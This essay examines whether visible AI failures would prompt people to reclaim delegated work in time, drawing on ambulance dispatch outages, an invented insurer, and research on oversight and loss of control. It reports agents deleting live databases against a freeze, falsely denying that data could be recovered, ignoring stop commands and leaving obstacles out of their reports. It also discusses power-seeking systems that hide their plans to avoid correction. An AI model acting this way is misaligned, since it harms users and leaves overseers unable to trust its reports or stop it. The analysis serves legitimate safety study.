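# Would visible AI malfunctions lead people to take back control in time?

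## What taking control back in time requires

Delegating to an AI system means giving it a task or a decision to carry out without a person approving each step. Coding agents edit software this way, and organisations have for decades let simpler programs approve payments or choose which ambulance to send. Some of these systems malfunction visibly, meaning that people outside the system can see that it has failed, whether or not they understand why. A visible malfunction that does limited harm could act as a warning shot, prompting people to take control back before something worse happens. People working on AI safety disagree about whether people would respond that way and whether they would still be able to, and much of the disagreement depends on what taking control back involves.

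AI systems can come to run an operation without seizing control. Typically a manager lets software propose decisions and has staff approve them. Most of the proposals are good and the approvals slow the work, so the manager stops requiring approval for routine cases and later for nearly all cases. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that delegating assigns authority and responsibility as well as splitting up work, so each of these steps gives the software some power to decide. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, warns that organisations under productivity pressure ratchet delegation upward. Organisations can then drift into rewriting procedures around AI dashboards, hiring staff into jobs that assume the AI will be there, and practising manual operation less often, according to *Proving human fallback before AI runs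 the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* extends the pattern to society at large. If AI systems come to decide better, faster or more cheaply than people do, people will hand them most decisions, and humans will then no longer control the future. (The argument also has AI systems capturing decisions that nobody gave them, but it seems to go through without that step.)

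The absence of force is also a reason for hope, because people who gave power away by choice could presumably choose to take it back. AI Impacts lists a similar counterargument, that people already own software far better than them at particular tasks and owning it has not generally disempowered them. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how this might stop being true. He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees, who would not want the change undone, could stop anyone who tried to undo it. This thought experiment involves delegation on an enormous scale, and there could still be a long period beforehand in which people could change their minds. The practical question is how long that period lasts and how much people can get done in it.

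### Halting, restricting, reverting and repairing

Taking control back means regaining the power to decide what happens. People can halt a system, restrict it by narrowing what it may do without approval, or revert by returning the task to people or to an older system that people control. Engineers can also repair the failed system and keep it in charge. Repair may be the right response to the fault, but it does not take control back, because the system keeps the same authority.

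The London Ambulance Service has done all of these with its dispatch computers, which ran conventional software, not AI. In the months before 26 October 1992, staff took emergency calls on a new computer system but also printed paper copies, and they could override the computer's choice of vehicle. On 26 October the service stopped using paper, rearranged the control room and began sending only the ambulances that the computer proposed. The official inquiry, South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), found that the program needed near-perfect information about each vehicle's location and availability, and that as the day got busier, errors accumulated that staff in the new layout could no longer easily spot and correct. The computer sent several vehicles to one incident or passed over the nearest vehicle. Callers rang again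 to ask where their ambulance was, and average ringing times peaked at around ten minutes.

If a manager had switched the computer off that afternoon, all allocations, good and bad, would have stopped while calls kept arriving at a control room with no paper records to work from. Restoring control takes more than halting the automated system. It also requires a fallback, meaning the people, tools and procedures that can do the task when the system is off.

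On the afternoon of 27 October the service chose to restrict the system. Staff still took calls on the computer, but they printed the details and contacted the station nearest each incident to find a vehicle. They had worked in much the same way until two days earlier, which presumably made it easy to go back. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November a programming error brought the whole system down, the standby computer did not take over, and the control room reverted fully to paper. The inquiry found that the disruption was small because few calls come in at that hour.

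A manual fallback can be too slow to handle the load when a computer system fails. The London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes a failure half an hour into the busiest night of the year, when the service regularly gets more than 2,500 calls between midnight and six instead of the usual 700 to 800. Staff switched to a paper system they had trained on regularly, but it was much slower and could not keep up. Other agencies had to answer 494 calls. The computer was available again within 90 minutes, but normal working took a further four hours because staff had to enter the paper records into it. Reviewers found that one patient who died had potentially waited longer for treatment because of the call volume and the manual dispatching. In April the service deliberately took the computer down on a quiet night and used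 essentially the same paper procedure until 13:30 the next day, with no measurable delays.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and these cases fit that definition. Staff in a control room with a dead computer and no paper have complete power over the computer but very little control over whether ambulances reach patients. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

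Reverting also differs from undoing what the system has already done. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the properties of a task, meaning whether its effects can be undone. An agent's draft email is reversible in this sense, but a sent one is not. *HAIF* calls the arrangement itself reversible if a team can reassign the work to people "without friction or stigma", which is the sense that matters when people ask whether they could take control back. A company can have one kind of reversibility without the other. It can close an agent's account in a minute even though it cannot unsend the agent's emails. It may also lose the last employees who could have written the agent's drafts, even if every draft is harmless and deletable.

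### The timing comparison

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Each part takes time, and people have only so much of it. The window for reversal is the period in which taking control back is still possible at a cost people will accept. Starting the clock when the fault begins, people take control back in time if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{restore}} < W$$

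where the terms on the left are the time to notice the malfunction, the time to decide to revert, and the time to get human operation working again, and $W$ is the time left before the window closes.

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to settle claims, and a software update makes it reject valid claims for water damage. Complaints come in, and a manager sees the pattern on day 6. The directors spend 21 days arguing over whether to have the supplier patch the system or to bring back human claims handlers, and they choose the handlers. But the insurer let its handlers go two years ago, and hiring and training enough new ones takes 150 days, so they would not be ready until day 177. That is 57 days too late, because the last supervisors who can teach the work retire on day 120, and rebuilding the department after that would cost more than the directors are willing to pay.

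Better monitoring barely helps in this case. If the manager had spotted the fault on the first day, the total would have been 171 days, and if the directors had also decided immediately, it would still have been 150. If the insurer had kept enough experienced handlers to restore the department in 60 days, the total would have been 87, and it would have regained control with a month to spare. Monitoring would matter more if the fault stayed hidden for five months, because the available time would run out before anyone had a decision to make.

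Switching the system off early, on day 27, would not solve the insurer's problem either, because 60,000 claims would go unanswered while the directors waited for the new staff. An insurer might survive that, but an ambulance service cannot leave calls waiting for even an hour. Restricting the system is a more promising stopgap, since a handful of people could review just the rejected water-damage claims while the insurer hires.

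The inequality ignores overlap between the steps and changes in the window. A cautious insurer could start recruiting while its directors still argue, so the plain sum is a pessimistic estimate. The window shortens each time an experienced employee leaves, and in an operation that delegated long ago $W$ may already be zero when the first serious fault appears. But a frightening malfunction may make people willing to sacrifice more to regain control and so keep the window open longer, which is one way a warning shot could work.

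Slow noticing may cost more than the days it uses up, because one failure can make the next more likely. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model an AI agent's errors as a Hawkes process, a type of random process in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In simplified form the rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{s_i < t} \phi(t - s_i)$$

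where $\mu$ is a baseline rate, the $s_i$ are the times of earlier errors, and $\phi$ is a boost that fades as an error recedes into the past. They checked whether error history helps prediction on records of coding agents at work (163 sessions) and on 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents carry out multi-step tasks. In both sets, models that kept track of earlier errors predicted later ones better than matched models that did not. Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and the error labels in the coding records are provisional, so this is modest evidence that failures cluster.

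Yan and colleagues use their main model to work out when a supervisor should take over from the agent and when to hand work back, given that supervision costs money and every handover carries a fee. They assume that the supervisor sees errors promptly, but note that detection delays could let errors build up before the takeover, which may make it worth supervising more steadily from the start. They also assume a human controller who is expensive but reliable and available throughout. That is often reasonable for a coding project, but the invented insurer has no such person and spends most of its 177 days finding and training one.

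### When regaining control is costly and when it is impossible

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and some consider it implausible. The report's chapter on loss of control covers the active kind, in which AI systems undermine oversight. A footnote sets aside the passive kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that human control erodes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both kinds with one definition, which includes scenarios in which people passively cede control. Delegation that people cannot undo is of the passive kind, so it has received less attention in that literature than deception or resistance to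 shutdown.

A visible malfunction can persuade people to make large sacrifices to regain control of an AI system, but it can't help them once regaining control is impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its classification on whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible". If it is extremely costly, people need a response plan: contain the system, remove the threat, then recover. If it is impossible, no response plan helps, so people have to prevent the situation or change infrastructure beforehand so that recovery would be extremely costly instead of impossible.

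For delegated work, the window usually closes before that point, when taking control back would require more money and time than people will accept. A city could rebuild a paper dispatch room from nothing, but it would be very expensive and take many months. If nobody will fund the work, the city is as stuck with its computer as it would be if rebuilding were impossible, except that a bad enough failure might change the funders' minds.

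At the scale of a whole society, this problem is called gradual disempowerment. People lose influence through many small delegations, without any sudden seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues set out the idea in 2025. In Chin and colleagues' summary, the economy, culture and states could each drift away from human preferences as AI takes over work within them, until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Competition drives much of this delegation. Gruetzemacher classifies gradual disempowerment as accidental loss of control and treats it as extremely difficult to reverse, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could become effectively irreversible. On either account, each delegation looks sensible by itself, so there may be no single failure large enough to make people reconsider the whole process.

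A visible malfunction leads to restored human control only if six conditions are met. Someone must notice the failure, and someone must be able to stop the system. People must still have the skill to do the work, and enough of them must be available, with usable tools. Whoever is in charge must decide to revert even when a repair would be easier. The organisation must then withstand competition from rivals that kept their systems running. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met, all six would be met about 26% of the time ($0.8^6 \approx 0.26$). In practice, the conditions are not independent. A shocking failure could make people quicker both to notice and to decide, and years of reliable operation could reduce skill, staffing and the will to revert together.

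## The argument that visible failures bring correction

Optimists expect visible malfunctions to lead to correction, because a failure reveals something new about the system, costs the operator money, and gives regulators a reason to step in. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, expect its large economic effects to take decades, and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies. They predict that companies will always be tempted to let AI systems run bigger tasks from end to end, but that this will make the systems harder to understand and control, and that the resulting safety risks "will act as a natural check against ceding too much control".

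### Information, cost and regulation

People can learn about a system's faults with little harm if it fails while it is still doing unimportant work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations hand over consequential decisions only after a system has proved reliable at lesser ones. They imagine someone sending a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so nobody would put a system that followed instructions so literally in charge of anything important. Self-driving cars went through this process slowly, over more than two decades. Each improvement let companies try the cars in more realistic conditions, which produced data for the next improvement, and the danger of accidents limited the size of each step.

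One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows how early tests can mislead. Epic's software for predicting sepsis looked accurate when the company validated it internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of the model's inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so its accuracy in testing came partly from detecting cases that physicians were already treating. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to explain why complex AI spreads slowly in risky fields.

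Failures also cost money. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that worked on self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and has the best safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence, fell behind Waymo and moved to shut down. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell the unit. Tesla has been aggressive too, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave open how much that will cost the company. They believe the link between safety and commercial success is causal. Four companies are a small sample, and safety was only one factor in Uber's failure, but Cruise is fairly convincing evidence of a causal link because a company can't run a robotaxi service without a licence.

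Waymo's cars have no human drivers either. The market corrected Cruise's failures by favouring a more careful company that automates the same job. That is a success in preventing accidents, but it does very little to address the worry that people will be unable to take driving back.

Regulation could do more, since a rule can bind every company at once. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move past a set limit. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to older industries, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation, where companies competed by cutting corners on safety. They could do this because other people suffered much of the harm and customers could not easily judge the danger. Once regulation made the companies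 pay for that harm, they stopped competing this way. Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear power as an example of the public doing more than correcting a problem. People near the plants bore the risk of accidents, and the backlash severely held back the technology in many countries.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this correction might fail. Social media companies, for example, have competed to make their feeds rely more on recommendation algorithms, which critics blame for many social ills, and regulators have been slow to act. Researchers still disagree about how these algorithms have affected people, whereas a car crash has an obvious culprit. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about an operator so large that it could do catastrophic damage before going bankrupt, and about adoption so fast that regulators act too late. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

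Their more recent writing keeps the framework but adds more conditions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they still prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to restrictions on what AI companies can release. Their model is the early internet, where worms caused billions of dollars of damage and people responded with better browsers, faster patching and rewards for reporting bugs. They concede that the transition was painful, that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking resilience needs, and that it has yet to take concrete action even on measures both camps support, such as auditing. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance because AI systems start improving themselves.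 By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were calling for serious institutional reform and describing resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

These concessions mostly affect the regulatory mechanism. If governments respond poorly even when everyone agrees on the remedy, a visible failure may create an opportunity to regulate without leading to regulation. The other two mechanisms depend more on pace, because early failures are useful only if people have time to learn from them before they give the system more responsibility.

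### How people react to an algorithm's mistakes

The argument assumes that people who see a machine fail become less willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in five experiments for *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In one, participants used application data to predict how well MBA students had done on their course. Some participants first watched a statistical model make practice predictions and saw how far off it was. Others made practice predictions themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's predictions or on their own.

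Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In their study, about two thirds of the participants who had not seen the algorithm at work chose to use it, compared with only about a quarter of those who had. The algorithm was more accurate than the participants, and even people who had just seen it outperform them tended to reject it.

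This is good evidence for the optimists. Seeing errors was enough to make people take a job back from a machine that did it better, so if anything they were too ready to revert. But they faced almost no obstacles. They could do the task themselves, choosing their own predictions cost nothing up front, and they had no colleagues to persuade or competitors to fear. The experiment tests one of the six conditions for restoring control, the decision to revert, and more or less guarantees the other five.

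In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three psychologists found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions slightly. Participants predicted school students' scores on a standardised maths test, knowing that the model made errors. About a third chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could make small adjustments. They were about as willing to use it when they could move a prediction by two percentile points as when they could move it by ten.

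Keeping the model was sensible in that experiment because its forecasts were better. But the same tendency could keep a system in use when it should be removed. An operator could give staff an override that changes very little, and the staff might then feel enough in control to stop asking to return to the old way of working.

Repairing an AI's faults may also restore people's trust in it. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger et al., 2021) compared how much people relied on human and algorithmic advisers, and found no difference when the advisers were unfamiliar. Once people had got to know an adviser that made errors, they relied less on the algorithm than on the human, but this difference disappeared if the algorithm showed that it could learn. AI companies release new versions constantly, so a customer who sees a failure will often see an improvement soon afterwards. The improvement could restore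 trust well before anyone has arranged to take back control, and it may hide a fault without removing it.

### Carlsmith's estimate of correction

The argument is harder to make for a system that works to keep whatever power it has. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, considers future AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks such as scientific research or military strategy. Some of them might seek power in ways that nobody intended. He uses "correction" to mean that people notice this and stop it. Correction would sometimes be easy, as when a lab sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, but it might be very difficult if a system had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

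Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave where people can catch them, and large incidents to lead to recalls, new laws, changed markets and perhaps international agreements. He thinks a frightening enough failure might lead to bans that would seem out of the question beforehand. He notes that people have held back from human cloning, and that nuclear accidents contributed to a large fall in the use of nuclear power in countries like the US, plausibly larger than was good for them. He also expects a power-seeking system to face a world better defended than today's, with other AI systems helping people detect and contain it.

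Carlsmith still thinks that relying on warning shots would be too optimistic, because people can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will catch, so warnings could become rarer while the underlying problem remains, and people could mistake this for success. Some developers will carry on regardless, because they think the risk is small or because the profits are large. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse decades later.

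He then puts numbers on the argument. The risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 is a product of six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

The first three factors are the chances that such systems become feasible, that there are strong incentives to build them, and that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. The fourth, 65%, is the chance that deployed systems then seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth, 40%, is the chance that this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The last is the chance that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

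Correction enters Carlsmith's estimate twice, though people sometimes read the 40% as his whole view of it. He expects a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure, so in giving such failures a 65% chance, he is already judging that people will probably not respond to the warnings well enough. Given the first three steps, the chance of both trillion-dollar failures and permanent disempowerment is $0.65 \times 0.40 = 0.26$. That leaves a 74% chance that people either avoid the failures or stop them short of permanent disempowerment.

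In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The June 2022 version of the report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, still contains the original multiplication. He gave no new figures for the separate steps in the note, so it's unclear whether he became more pessimistic about correction. Doubling either the fifth factor, to 80%, or the third would bring the total to about 10%. Carlsmith calls all of these numbers subjective and unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%.

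### Whether warnings come before the danger

A failure that reached Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold would be a very large warning. One participant in an online discussion of warning shots estimated how likely smaller and larger ones are. The participant assumed that AI capabilities do not jump suddenly, and that the relevant safety problem is still unsolved when AI systems that could deliberately cause the level of damage in question are doing a significant amount of work.

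| Severity of the warning | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to reputation | An assistant falsely says it can't use a scheduling tool | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage and huge news | An AI system blows up an enemy building and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
| Attempted takeover | An AI system tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

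The last row leaves out takeover attempts that only other AI systems stop, on the grounds that people would already have lost meaningful control. These are one person's guesses about whether the failures will happen, and they don't cover whether anyone would respond. If there were an even chance that people would respond adequately to a major warning, the 60% would become 30%. Another researcher whose view came up in the same discussion expected no warning for deception, because a model with the goal of taking over the world could wait until it was able to succeed.

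*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), develops this into the main objection to the optimistic view. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a hostile superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at essentially everything, would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that people survive and learn from will therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people may draw a lesson that fits only that system. For example, if a terrorist tricked an AI model into helping to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue for building more powerful AI, either to defend against pandemics or because a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

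Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers can learn much of use from AI failures. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, a pure-oxygen atmosphere and flammable materials in the cabin. They understood every component, so they could fix the design, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. AI developers train their models instead of designing them part by part, so they can't trace a model's bad behaviour in the same way. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, developers typically retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

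Their evidence on public reaction is more mixed. They say that people have mostly shrugged off models that cheated on coding tasks or tried to escape in laboratory tests, partly because each incident was contrived or harmless. Nobody could ignore COVID-19, and they argue that researchers' inability to rule out a laboratory accident as its cause was reason enough to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Yet in August 2025 such research was continuing largely unrestricted worldwide, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. As a counterexample, they cite the invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks, but some officials already wanted to topple its government and used the opportunity. A shock caused by a weak AI system might likewise lead to strict limits on stronger ones, if people in government had already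 prepared those limits.

How much of this applies to delegated work depends on the kind of failure. A system that hides its intentions could well stay quiet until it was too late to stop it. Carlsmith makes the related point that a system may come to understand the benefits of power at the same time as it comes to understand how to avoid getting caught. But developers replace models often, so a system with goals of its own might act early and badly because any better chance would go to its successor. AI abilities are also uneven enough that a system could overestimate its chances. An insurer's claims software that wrongly rejects claims has no strategy. It fails whenever the fault occurs, and its failures alert people to a problem in the same system they need to take control back from.

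The risk that people may draw the wrong lesson from a failure is harder to dismiss. The insurer's directors could conclude from the rejected claims that they need a newer version of the software, much as the AI companies Yudkowsky and Soares describe conclude that the world needs a smarter model. A newer version might even fix that fault, but the insurer would still have no claims handlers when the next one appeared.

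People's starting views also limit what a warning can do. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about the risk from AI and looked for evidence that would change their minds. The strongest candidate was a finding by an evaluation group that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise the sceptics' probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Even after such a large increase, someone who sees a 1% risk may still refuse to pay for expensive precautions.

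### What makes a warning shot effective

A 2026 analysis of warning shots for superintelligence, whose aim is a halt to the most advanced AI development, sets out eight criteria for one that leads to effective action:

- **Likely:** the event is plausible enough that people can expect it to happen.
- **Timely:** it happens while people can still act.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
- **Sudden:** the harm arrives over a short period, so people do not get used to it.
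- **Unexpected:** it surprises people enough to make them re-examine their beliefs.
- **Attributed to AI:** people think AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- **Producing backlash:** it makes people hostile to further AI development, not keener on it.
- **Response available:** a workable policy already exists and has well-placed advocates.

The analysis includes an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure, although this would be misuse of AI rather than a malfunction. Such an attack is likely. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, before capable AI agents existed, and in 2025 Anthropic disrupted a hacking operation in which an AI agent had done most of the work. It would probably come early enough for people to respond, since attacks like this are already possible.

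Such an attack could also be visceral, but that depends more on how much it disrupts daily life than on how much technical damage it does. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The attack did not reach the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations, and people queued to panic-buy petrol. The attack on Ukraine's grid was more sophisticated but left little impression outside the security community.

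It is doubtful that attacks would meet the next two criteria. They may grow worse gradually, without any moment that everyone remembers, and after years of warnings few people would be surprised. Attribution looks easier, because investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent by how fast it works, and the company that runs the model may report the misuse itself.

The case is weakest on backlash against AI. The skills that let an AI system attack a network also help defenders find the weak points first, so a serious attack is a good argument for buying more AI. If a hostile country were responsible, the public would probably direct its anger at that country. Such an attack could therefore be a dramatic warning and still leave people relying on AI more than before. The analysis does not grade cases on whether a response is available, because that depends on preparation and hardly at all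 on the event.

It's less clear that all eight criteria are needed even for a whole society. According to the analysis itself, people might recognize a danger without a sudden event, and progress could come through several smaller shocks and imperfect policies. The criteria are best read as conditions that help.

Several of the criteria do not apply when a single operator has to act. For the insurer whose software rejects valid water-damage claims, the failure does not have to be visceral, because a manager whose job includes reading complaint figures can act on a spreadsheet. It does not have to be sudden either. If the insurer has decided in advance to stop automatic rejections whenever more than 3% of them are overturned on appeal, a slow rise will trigger the rule just as a jump would. Surprise may even hinder correction, since an operator that expected this kind of failure is more likely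 to have a plan for it.

The criteria for timing and attribution are stricter for the insurer. It has to finish rebuilding its department before its last experienced supervisors retire, and a warning on day 100 would be far too late. It also has to identify the cause correctly. A public that wrongly blames AI for a disaster may still support useful limits on AI, but an insurer that blames its call centre for a fault in its claims software will fix the wrong thing.

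A single operator can return to human handlers without public hostility, but someone in charge has to prefer them to another patch. Public hostility can still help from outside. Cruise's cars came off the road without the company having to turn against self-driving cars, because regulators could take away its licence. An operator without such a regulator has to make the choice itself, while its supplier offers a repair that is quicker and cheaper than hiring people.

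The biggest difference between a society and the insurer is in the response available to each. A society can respond to a malfunction by adopting a policy that has advocates, but the insurer needs people who can settle claims, and even a shocking malfunction does not provide them.

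## Which malfunctions are noticed, and what repairs can hide

Somebody has to notice a malfunction before the insurer or anyone else can respond to it. In the Carnegie Mellon University study *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 reported incidents in which an AI agent failed someone who used or encountered it. They concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent does between points of human involvement. The operator decides this when setting up the agent, so the same model's failures could be noticed at one company and missed at another.

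### What people could see and stop in 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records in two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They looked for 98 named agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot", and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then read the news reports behind each candidate and excluded 255 because the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the harm had not come from the agent's interactions with people. To check what the search had missed, they screened 280 of the remaining records and found 23 that qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in total, though all 23 fit the existing categories.

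They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, developed from the incidents themselves over more than sixteen rounds of revision. They also coded the agent's autonomy as low if a person took part at each step, as in a conversation with a chatbot, and high if the agent took the lead while people only delegated, approved or watched. Two researchers coded 139 of the incidents separately and mostly agreed, then divided up the rest. Four of the 12 kinds matter most for taking back control.

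| What went wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected people or later steps | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but too late for anyone to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to intervene and did not regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| The people affected could not undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

One incident can appear in several rows, so the rows don't sum to the number of incidents. The counts cover reported cases and don't show how often agents fail in each way. Even the 152 "undetected" failures were eventually discovered, or nobody could have written about them. The study misses faults that nobody ever found and most faults that an employee caught and fixed within the hour. The share of agent failures that go unnoticed at first could therefore be much higher or much lower than 22%.

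In the low-autonomy cases, the error was usually in a finished piece of work that looked fine. Deloitte gave an Australian government department a A$440,000 report containing invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. An agent with more autonomy can carry its own mistake into everything it does next. An agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds websites, wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and let everyone else in. The publishing process didn't catch the flaw, and more than 170 applications went out with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

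Other agents fail obviously but too fast for anyone to react. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. This was probably worse for PocketOS than a slow, quiet fault, but it was a better warning to everyone else because people learned at once that an agent had held access it should never have had.

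Of the 60 incidents in which people saw the failure too late to stop it, 54 involved high autonomy. Wang and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from the size of such differences. Their incidents span a decade, and most of the highly autonomous agents come from its later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. The direction is still what one would expect, because an agent that works through many steps alone may come back to its user only when it has finished. In some of the 42 cases where people tried to intervene, the agent carried on after a command to stop.

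People can also stop monitoring a system after it has worked well for a long time. Wang and colleagues include a fatal crash in which a Tesla drove under a tractor-trailer. The driver had used the car's Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He presumably found the warnings easy to ignore after months of ignoring them without harm.

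### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

The user of a highly autonomous agent often learns what happened from the agent's own report, so a gap in the report can hide a failure. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models, released in November 2026, more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did in two tests. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the same finding about omissions from the models' system card, OpenAI's safety report on them. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions.

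A missing file is a valuable warning because it comes before anyone has been harmed. For example, the insurer might have an agent compare each day's rejected claims with the customers' policies, and one night the folder of older policies might disappear. If the agent reports this, the manager can restore the folder the next morning. If the agent checks only the claims it can and reports that it has finished, the manager sees no sign of a problem. Claims from long-standing customers then go unchecked until enough of those customers complain, which could take weeks.

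Once the complaints arrive, the manager still has to work out which of the nightly reports were incomplete before anyone can tell how many customers to compensate. The directors have seen weeks of clean reports, so some will reasonably doubt that there is a serious problem. An unreported obstacle therefore lengthens the time to notice, $t_{\text{notice}}$, and probably the time to decide, $t_{\text{decide}}$. It may also lead the manager to check the agent's work less often in the meantime.

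### Two repairs and what they left delegated

When people notice a failure, they usually repair the system and keep using it. Wang and colleagues give no count of how operators responded, so this claim rests on individual cases and on the incentives to repair, which are strong. A patch is normally quick, and the supplier, which wants to keep its customers, can send the same one to all of them. Most failures also concern one thing a system did while doing many others acceptably, so removing the whole system can look like an overreaction.

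Products also often lack a middle option between leaving a feature on and turning it off. Wang and colleagues found that products gave users a way to hand over authority but almost no way to limit it. When one of Figma's design tools kept reproducing Apple's Weather app, the company disabled the feature for everyone because it had no narrower option. A company that depends on a feature will be reluctant to disable it, so it is left with patching it.

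In July 2025, Replit had to respond to a very public failure of its coding agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was several days into an experiment in building software with the agent when it deleted his live database, despite his freeze on all changes. It then told him he could not get the data back. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that Replit's rollback function had worked after all. If he had trusted the agent's answer, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

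Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes within days. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change the code. Masad offered Lemkin a refund, according to NDTV, and promised to investigate what had happened.

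Separating the databases is a good repair. As Wang and colleagues point out, a ban typed into a prompt is just another request for the agent to weigh against others. An agent that has no access to the live database can't delete it, however it interprets its instructions. The separation therefore restricts the agent as well as repairing a fault, and it gave Replit's customers back some control. But the agent still wrote and ran their code. The changes Masad announced also worked around two of the faults without explaining them. The agent had ignored an order to change nothing, and it had given a false answer about recovery.

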